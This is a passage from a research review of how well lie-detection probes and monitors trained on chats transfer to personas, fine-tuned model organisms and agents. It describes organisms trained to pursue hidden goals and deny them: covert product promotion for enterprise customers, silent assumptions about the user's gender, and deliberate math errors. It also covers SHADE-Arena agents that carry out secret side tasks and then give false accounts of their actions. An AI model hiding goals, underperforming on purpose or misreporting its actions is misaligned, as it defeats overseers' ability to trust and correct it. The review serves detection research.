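Finally, they trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from activations at the end of each task prompt. They used 4,000 tasks for fitting, 1,000 for setting the penalty on the weights and 1,000 for testing. The tasks included real user requests, math problems and harmful requests.

The probe's predicted utilities correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.867 on Gemma and 0.943 on Qwen. When the researchers held out a whole topic, such as coding, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872. A probe could achieve some of this correlation by recognizing the kind of task, so the researchers trained the same kind of probe on vectors from a text encoder, a separate model that represents the content of a text. This baseline did worse on both models, and the gap was wider on held-out topics.

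They then gave the models a prompt describing an evil character who enjoys cruelty. They compared 500 harmful requests with harmless versions on the same topics, each followed by a prewritten response that complied. On average, Gemma's probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 lower than the harmless ones under the default assistant, but 1.15 higher under the evil persona. The text encoder's difference shrank from −3.23 to −1.01 but stayed negative, so the content of the conversation does not easily explain the reversal. The reversal occurred only on Gemma at the end of the response. On Qwen, and at the end of the user's request on both models, the difference moved toward zero without crossing it.

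The evil persona's choices provide a more direct test. Its utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the assistant's, so a probe that only reproduced the assistant's preferences should also have correlated negatively with the evil persona's utilities. The probe's correlation with them was +0.243, so the direction carries some information about what the evil persona prefers, although it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in those utilities.

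The probes also still reflected much of the persona they were trained on. When Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on one non-default persona and tested it on another, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the tested persona's preferences and 0.67 with the training persona's. Training on four personas instead of one, with the same number of tasks, raised the average correlation on a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71. Mahadik and Skapars' persona coordinates gave a similar benefit. A direction trained on a single persona thus follows the current persona only in part.

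Steering gave the clearest result. The researchers added the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracted it from those of the other. As they varied the strength, the chance that Gemma chose the first task went from about 0.01 to 0.99, while a random direction had no effect. The assistant's direction also shifted the choices of six other personas, moving their average chance of choosing the first task from about 0.05 to 0.95. It could even make the evil character choose helpful tasks. In open-ended replies, adding the direction raised a judge's average rating of how evil that character was from 3.1 to 4.9, while the assistant's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale.

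Two results limit what this shows. On Qwen, steering at a comparable strength changed the probability of a choice by at most 0.06, even though the probe predicted utilities better there. On Gemma, removing the direction from the activations left at least 98% of choices unchanged, so the model can choose without it.

The transfer may also depend on how the model acquired the character. When Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen to be a sadist, the assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's utilities, and the sadist's probe correlated at 0.05 with the assistant's. Within their own settings, these probes reached 0.94 and 0.71. But training a character into the weights does not always prevent transfer. The preferences of a Llama-3.1-8B model trained to hide malice in its advice correlated at −0.14 with the original model's, but the original model's probe still predicted them at 0.25.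 The 0.25 is somewhat optimistic because it uses the best layer for each character.

### A denial that depends on the customer

In the examples so far, a false statement is false whoever makes it. *Telling FIBS* describes a model organism for which the same denial is a lie in one context and arguably true in another. The contexts differ only in one line of the system prompt, which gives the customer's tier as enterprise or free. With enterprise customers, the model recommends renting computer chips from Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider, and denies having a goal of doing so.

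The researchers built the organism by training Qwen3.6-27B to imitate a teacher, which was the same model with the hidden goal added to its prompt for enterprise customers. The organism's own prompt never included the goal. For free customers, the teacher and the organism had identical prompts, which kept the organism close to the original model. On new questions about chips, the organism recommended Bird Labs in 158 of 159 enterprise cases and in none of 159 free cases. It denied the goal in every scored interrogation under both tiers.

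Their detector reads the activations after the follow-up question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compares its scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". It is a small transformer that uses several layers and tokens, but combined linear probes did about equally well under the enterprise tier. The researchers had trained these detectors mainly on statements that contradict something earlier in the same transcript, so hiding a goal was a new kind of lie for them.

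| Customer tier | AUROC for denials of the model's own goal | Recall at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 0.997 | 94% |
| Free | 0.745 | 2% |

The researchers suggest that the difference arises because the free-tier persona in some sense "believes" it has no hidden goal. If so, its denials were sincere, and the detector did not miss any lies under the free tier. The result also fits a simpler explanation that doesn't require the personas to have different beliefs. Training kept the free-tier model close to one that never had the goal, so there may have been little for any detector to find.

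Sincere denials should score no higher than other honest answers, so the 0.745 needs a separate explanation. The goal may have left a trace in the weights that is slightly active under both tiers. The detector may instead be responding to the topic, since the positive cases concern Bird Labs and the negative ones concern other goals. Scoring the original model's answers to the same questions would show how much of the 0.745 comes from the questions alone.

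Under either account, an auditor who questioned the model only as a free customer would find no sign of a goal that it pursues with almost every enterprise customer. The researchers acknowledge that probes may detect nothing if the harmful persona is not active during the test.

They also found that context can make a hidden behavior easier to detect. One of their other organisms deliberately answers math questions wrongly in English. When asked about this at the start of a conversation, it denied the behavior, and the detector separated these lies from honest denials with an AUROC of only 0.63. After a turn in which it had answered a math question wrongly, the AUROC was 0.93. Scores rose for all eight organisms. The earlier turn may have activated the persona that has the goal. It also put a wrong answer into the transcript, which the later denial contradicts, and the researchers had trained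 the detector on contradictions of that kind.

### What to expect over a long agent task

These results allow the conclusion that a direction encodes a stable role, such as what the current character believes or wants, which different characters fill differently. They also allow the conclusion that the direction's scores are not evidence of a trait of the model, because the same weights can produce opposite scores. Both conclusions can hold if the scores describe the current character rather than the model as a whole.

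The evidence that a direction keeps the same role across personas is mixed. Steering with one preference direction controlled every prompted persona on Gemma, and the factuality margin changed with the speaker. But preference probes predicted the preferences of the persona they were trained on better than those of the persona being tested, and the truth score hardly changed when Llama played historical characters. Treating the role as fixed is therefore at best an approximation that works for some directions and models.

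The evidence against inferring a trait of the model is stronger, because a few clear reversals are enough to show that the inference is unsafe. Chat results can still be useful. Beckmann and Butlin consider several possible owners of an LLM's beliefs and preferences, including a single conversation, a stretch of conversation under one persona, and the mechanisms that produce a persona wherever it appears. If the beliefs and preferences belong to those mechanisms, chat results for the default assistant are evidence about an agent for as long as the agent remains that assistant.

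The stable-role view predicts that a chat-trained probe will keep working through a long agent task while the character stays the same, apart from losses due to format. If the character changes, a preference probe should still help predict which option the agent will choose, but its score will not indicate whether that option is harmful. A truth probe should miss falsehoods that the new character accepts. The probe in the earlier example had an AUROC of 0.98 and a recall of 75%. If 30% of the lies come after a change of character and score like honest statements, the AUROC stays at 0.98 for lies before the change but is 0.5 for lies after it. Over all the lies, the AUROC drops to 0.84 and recall to 53%. Resetting the threshold would not help, because the scores of honest statements have not changed.

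The view that scores reveal no trait of the model leads to a broader and less precise prediction. A clean record in chats would give little assurance about an agent with a different system prompt or further training, even if the weights had barely changed. Two deployments of one model could differ as much as two models do. Developers would have to test the probe in each deployment and with each character the agent might plausibly adopt.

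How much this matters depends on how often agents change persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) identifies a direction that tracks how far a model is from its default persona, and describes the model's position along it as "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompting and some natural conversations can move the model away from the default. According to the summary in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), the drift is greatest when a conversation turns to the model's own nature or involves a vulnerable user. Most coding and office tasks involve neither, so length alone need not cause drift in these tasks. Planted instructions or a role in the system prompt could still cause it.

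An agent also spends much of a task reading tool results, and the persona may not be active while it reads them. In a preliminary experiment on Qwen3-32B, Beckmann and Butlin found that activations during the user's turns hardly depended on which persona the model used in its replies. The persona seemed to persist through stored information from the model's own earlier words. After a conversation in which the model came to claim consciousness, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials. When the researchers edited only the stored information from its own words, it called itself a language model in all ten. If tool results work like user turns, a probe for the agent's character should be applied to text the agent wrote.

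Researchers could test agents directly with Lampinen and colleagues' method by copying an agent transcript at regular intervals, appending the same factual questions to each copy, and recording the probe's margin and the agent's answers. Some questions should be general and others about the task, such as whether the tests passed. If the margin and the answers reverse together, the direction is probably tracking the character. If the margin falls to near zero while the answers stay correct, the direction no longer tracks what the model treats as true, and the probe needs retraining.

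## Whether the labels mean the same thing in both settings

A chat-trained probe can also appear to fail because the responses labeled as lies in the target set are not lies. Suppose researchers train a model to fabricate citations and deny doing so. The transcripts could be identical whether or not the denials are lies. If the model internally represents that it fabricates citations, its denial is a lie, and a good probe should flag it. If training only taught it to answer "no" to such questions, the denial is not a lie, and a low score is correct.

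### Why strategic deception is hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to achieve a goal. The label depends on what the model believes and is trying to do, which researchers can't observe directly in a transcript.

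One obstacle is that simple mechanisms can produce deceptive behavior. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, not because it wants its owner to believe that it needs the toilet. But a poker player's bluff depends on what the player expects the opponent to think. Researchers have to vary the situation to tell such cases apart, for example by checking whether the dog stops whining when its owner is clearly skeptical. Smith and colleagues raise the same doubt about sleeper agents, which may be acting on a conditioned reflex when the trigger appears.

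A model that says something false while playing a role may not be trying to deceive, just as an actor who speaks a false line is not trying to deceive the audience. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered as if writing fiction, describing the agent's posture and gaze between lines of dialogue. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in MASK, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The insider-trading test is open to the same objection because its prompt casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha. A probe that transfers from instructed deception to this test may be transferring from one role to another.

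Prompts can also change what a model believes. To make Gemini lie about its identity, Smith and colleagues told it in its system prompt that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop this claim, whereas asking it to stop role-playing almost always made it abandon the MASK characters. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect, so obedience to the system prompt is probably not the whole explanation. They conclude that the prompt seems to have changed Gemini's belief about itself, which would make "I am Qwen" a mistake rather than a lie. However, the evidence is only behavioral, and a model that was lying persistently would also resist questioning.

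Researchers can avoid the question of intent by counting as deceptive any statement that the model believes to be false, but they still have to establish what the model believes. If they rely on its written reasoning, they will miss any deception that the model doesn't put into words. Because these difficulties can lead to mislabeled examples, a high transfer score is as hard to interpret as a low one.

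### Organisms that state the belief in their reasoning

Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of earlier model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. The researchers who built the models for the sandbagging audit described earlier wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". The blue team's failure in that audit is therefore weak evidence about lie detection.

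Cooney and colleagues then built 13 organisms of their own. For each hidden behavior, they wrote a system prompt, collected replies under it, had another model lightly edit them, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B on the edited replies without the prompt. One organism silently assumes that its user is a woman. When asked about this, it reasons that it does know the user's gender, then tells the user it has no such information.

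The researchers kept only replies whose reasoning clearly showed the belief. The training data included such reasoning, so the models might have been reciting it. To check, the researchers also set tasks in which the belief mattered only indirectly. For example, a gender organism asked to translate a sentence about buying a baguette into French chose feminine endings. The gender organisms acted on the trained gender in 60% of such tasks on Qwen3.5 and 78% on Qwen3.6. On 94% of new math questions, the organisms trained to fail at math in English reasoned about underperforming.

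The table gives median scores for lies told under a prompt and lies told by the trained model organisms. The follow-up probe reads the model's answer to a yes-or-no question about whether it lied. The last detector uses only the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions, not its activations.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
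|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The follow-up probe had the highest balanced accuracy, and Cooney and colleagues write that it retained the most signal. But it has the same median AUROC as the Apollo-style probe on the trained organisms, so most of its advantage probably comes from where its threshold fell. The Apollo-style probe still ranked lies above honest answers about three-quarters of the time.

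A judge model that read the reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected lies where the reasoning revealed what the lying model believed. They acknowledge that this is circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. A test set can therefore contain only lies that some method already detects.

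### Separating fine-tuning from the kind of lie

The trained organisms differ from the prompted ones in what they lie about and where the lie comes from. The prompted lie about gender described earlier is a control, because it uses the gender organisms' system prompts without the fine-tuning. The Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy was at chance on this control too, so fine-tuning cannot be the main reason it fails on lies about gender. The follow-up probe did well on the control, so Cooney and colleagues attribute its lower score on the trained versions to fine-tuning.

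The control covers only the gender organisms, where the follow-up probe's performance dropped relatively little. The probe's AUROC was 0.90 to 0.93 with the prompts, and *Telling FIBS* estimates that it was about 0.83 on the trained versions. On the other organisms, the AUROC was about 0.74, and there is no prompted control to explain that larger drop.

Fine-tuning also means that the belief is no longer stated in the text. A prompted model has the user's gender written in its context, so its denial contradicts that text, whereas a fine-tuned model's denial contradicts only what it learned in training. *Telling FIBS* calls the first a contextual falsehood and the second an introspective falsehood. The control cannot show whether fine-tuning disturbs the signal for lying or whether the probe works only when the contradiction is in the text.

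### Higher scores on the same organisms

Four months later, *Telling FIBS* reported much higher scores on the seven Qwen3.6 organisms from Cooney and colleagues and on the Bird Labs model described earlier. The table compares its main probe with a self-report score, which is the model's relative probability of admitting or denying that it was untruthful, and an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. For all three, the researchers removed the reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?"

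| Organism | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Oracle AUROC | Probe recall at 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 50% |
| Contextual optimism | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 42% |
| Fabricated citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 37% |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 17% |
| Deliberate math errors | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 5% |
| User assumed female | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 48% |
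| User assumed male | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 25% |
| Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 94% |

The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight organisms. Much of the apparent conflict with Cooney and colleagues' results comes from the choice of metric. On the seven shared organisms, the probe's median recall was 37% at a false-positive rate of at most 2%. That gives a balanced accuracy of about (0.37 + 0.98)/2, or 0.68, close to the 0.65 they reported for their follow-up probe. Their test was harder, because they set the threshold on ordinary replies rather than on each organism's own honest denials.

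The FIBS probe still ranks examples better than the follow-up probe. In a separate comparison without the added question, its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the follow-up probe. Part of the gap comes from capacity, since the FIBS probe combines six layers and many tokens, while the follow-up probe uses one of each. Linear probes trained on the FIBS data but limited to a single layer and token scored between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. Capacity therefore explains a little under half of the gap at the best layer and all of it at the worst.

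The training data may explain some of the rest. The follow-up probe was trained only on lies about cities, while FIBS contains 163,016 examples from 28 sources. *Telling FIBS* estimates that fewer than 1% of these have wrong labels, but it does not separate the effect of the data from other differences, such as the honest examples used for comparison. For honest examples, Cooney and colleagues used questions about other matters, such as the user's age, while *Telling FIBS* used denials of goals the organism did not have.

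The comparison also left the reasoning in the transcript. The reasoning states the hidden goal, so the denial contradicts earlier text, and most of the FIBS training examples train a probe to detect that kind of contradiction. The main test removed the reasoning and added a question. The average AUROC on the gender organisms was 0.95 with the reasoning and 0.82 in the main test, but on the four organisms in the table's first rows the average hardly changed. In the main test, combined linear probes had a median of 0.90 and the larger probe had 0.91, so added capacity mattered little there.

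Both studies kept only lies where the model's reasoning revealed the hidden goal, so neither can show how well probes detect deception that a model doesn't mention in its reasoning.

The table also helps distinguish bad probes from bad labels. On the gender organisms, the self-report and the oracle scored at least 0.96, so the model carries information about its lie that the probe partly misses. On the organism that makes deliberate math errors, the probe, the self-report and the oracle all did worse. *Telling FIBS* suggests that this organism does not necessarily believe in its hidden goal when someone asks about it without earlier context, which would explain why a wrong answer in the previous turn made its lies easier to detect.

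Yet this type of organism had passed Cooney and colleagues' belief check most convincingly, at 94%. That check showed that the model reasons about underperforming while it does math. When the model denies underperforming in a conversation without any math, the belief may not be active. Evidence that a model holds a belief in one context is therefore not enough to label its denial in another context a lie.

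### False speech that deceives nobody

A lie detector should ignore false statements that are not lies. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B with Apollo's two original probes, one trained on instructed facts and the other on role-play scenarios. They wrote prompts that produce false or deceptive-sounding text without any attempt to mislead, and counted how often each probe flagged the replies.

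Both probes flagged 87% to 100% of the replies in four of the tests: sarcasm, a game of giving only wrong answers, counterfactual statements, and an actor reciting a scripted lie. They flagged fewer than 36% when the model spoke as an alien or when it paraphrased or translated someone else's lie. The probes disagreed most when the model spoke as a medieval peasant. The role-play probe flagged 96% of those replies, and the instructed-facts probe flagged 4%.

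The recitals are especially informative because they repeat the lies from the role-play data word for word. The words are harmless only because of the surrounding scene, which neither probe's scores reflected enough. The low rate for the alien may be weaker evidence, since an alien can say true things. In the one example that Gupta, Nutter and colleagues print, the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country. All these rates also depend on the threshold, so part of the problem could be that role-play of any kind raises the scores.

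von Klinski and colleagues label similar speech in the opposite way. They count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant believes, even when it fits the character the model is playing. They defend this choice on safety grounds, because a false claim can harm a user whatever the reason for it. Their data contain 8,916 answers from three models, half from the default assistant and half from 15 characters such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician.

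Counting a sincere character's falsehood as a lie appears to reverse the ranking of Apollo's two probes. When true and false answers followed the same character prompt, the role-play probe had an AUROC of 0.819 and the instructed-facts probe only 0.438. The two studies used different questions and metrics, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that a ranking of probes can depend on the definition of a lie.

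The choice of honest examples can also affect a probe's score. Von Klinski and colleagues also compared each character's false answers with true answers given under the ordinary assistant prompt, so the prompt alone revealed the label. The follow-up probe scored 0.901 in that test, but 0.328 when both answers followed the character prompt. The score of a probe trained on DolusChat, a dataset of truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompts, barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901.

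### Lie type, depth and sparsity

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested how much these results depend on the kind of lie and on the probe's design. Liars' Bench collects lies written by open models and sorts them by the model's reason for lying and by what the lie is about. Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on 1,000 DolusChat examples and tested them on four parts of the benchmark. The table gives AUROC for logistic regression on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, at layers 20% and 66% of the way through the model. The ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on half of each test set.

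| What counts as a lie | 20% depth | 66% depth | Ceiling, 66% depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguing for a false identity, such as being human, on instruction | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender after training to hide it | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.95 |

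No depth was best for every kind of lie. Moving to the deeper layer improved results on identity and gender but reversed a weak positive result on hazardous questions. The best type of lie to train on also varied with the test set and depth. Exaggerations, fabrications and omissions were each the best training data in some cases, but a mixture of all three never was.

Sparse autoencoder features did not help. On Gemma-2-27B, logistic regression averaged 0.50 on ordinary activations and 0.48 on sparse features. More flexible classifiers gave no consistent gain either. Moustafa and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance, so the small differences may be noise.

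The ceilings suggest that the activations nearly always distinguish the two classes, but they are not exactly comparable to the transferred probes. The ceiling probe uses the activation after a follow-up question, while logistic regression averages activations over the whole reply.

The labels for hazardous questions are also doubtful. In an earlier version of this test, the user asks for a single letter and says that the correct one will help to build a bioweapon. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. A model that wanted to deceive the user would be unlikely to reveal this, so it may have been trying to refuse while still following the instruction to give a letter.

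Cooney and colleagues checked the answer key used for Llama-3.3-70B's replies in the same part of the benchmark. Their reviewing model disagreed with it for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest answers. The effect of such errors on a probe's score is easy to estimate. Let ε be the share of labeled lies that are really honest, and δ the share of labeled honest answers that are really lies. If mislabeled cases score like the class they belong to, then

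AUROC measured = ½ + (AUROC true − ½)(1 − ε − δ)

With ε = 0.34 and δ = 0.13, a perfect detector would score only about 0.77. That figure is probably too low, because a model that believes a wrong answer is still lying when it switches to another. But it is close to the ceilings of 0.75 and 0.82 that Moustafa and colleagues measured at their two depths in a different model.

By the same formula, random labeling errors pull a good probe's score toward 0.5 and push it below 0.5 only if ε and δ add up to more than 1. A score of 0.13 on denials of hazardous knowledge therefore needs another cause. Moustafa and colleagues propose that the model represents such a denial in the opposite way to an ordinary fabrication. The probe may also have learned to treat cautious replies as honest, which would lower its score because the lies in this test sound like refusals and the honest answers admit dangerous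 knowledge.

### What a target set must establish

Before a failed transfer counts as evidence against a shared feature, the target set needs evidence, from something other than the probe being tested, that the model believed each lie was false when it told it. The set also needs honest examples with the same wording and role as the lies, and it should define lying the same way the training data does. A probe trained on the target set should also score high at the same tokens and layers.

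The gender organisms come close to meeting these conditions. They acted on their belief about the user's gender in translations and other tasks, and their own yes-or-no answers separated lies from honest denials almost perfectly. The FIBS probe's scores of 0.81 and 0.83 on them therefore show real shortcomings in the probe. The scores are weaker evidence against a shared feature, because another probe trained on the same data could do better. For example, the combined linear probes scored 0.90 on the organism that assumes a female user, though only 0.76 on the other. The low score on deliberate math errors is not yet evidence against either the probe or a shared feature.

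An agent's beliefs are easiest to establish when they concern what has already happened in the transcript. *Telling FIBS* relied on such beliefs in SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which some agents receive secret instructions to carry out a harmful side task. After each tool call, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" Once the agent has started the side task, "no" is false whatever its motives, and its context contains the evidence of what it did. A false "no" here is the same kind of falsehood as in most of the training data.

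The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena and 0.980 in BashArena, a similar test with system administration tasks. The best monitors that read only the agent's visible actions and text reached 0.977 and 0.976. Steps before the side task began counted as negative cases, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting the secret instructions. The training data included some agent transcripts, so this is not a pure test of transfer from chats. Some agents also mentioned the side task openly in their own text.

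This result shows that probes trained mostly on conversations can recognize a false account of an agent's own actions. It does not show that they detect strategic deception, because these agents were following instructions. A more demanding test would compare two agents that make the same false claim that tests passed, one after seeing tool output that showed the failures and the other after seeing output that wrongly showed success. Only the first agent would have evidence that the claim was false.
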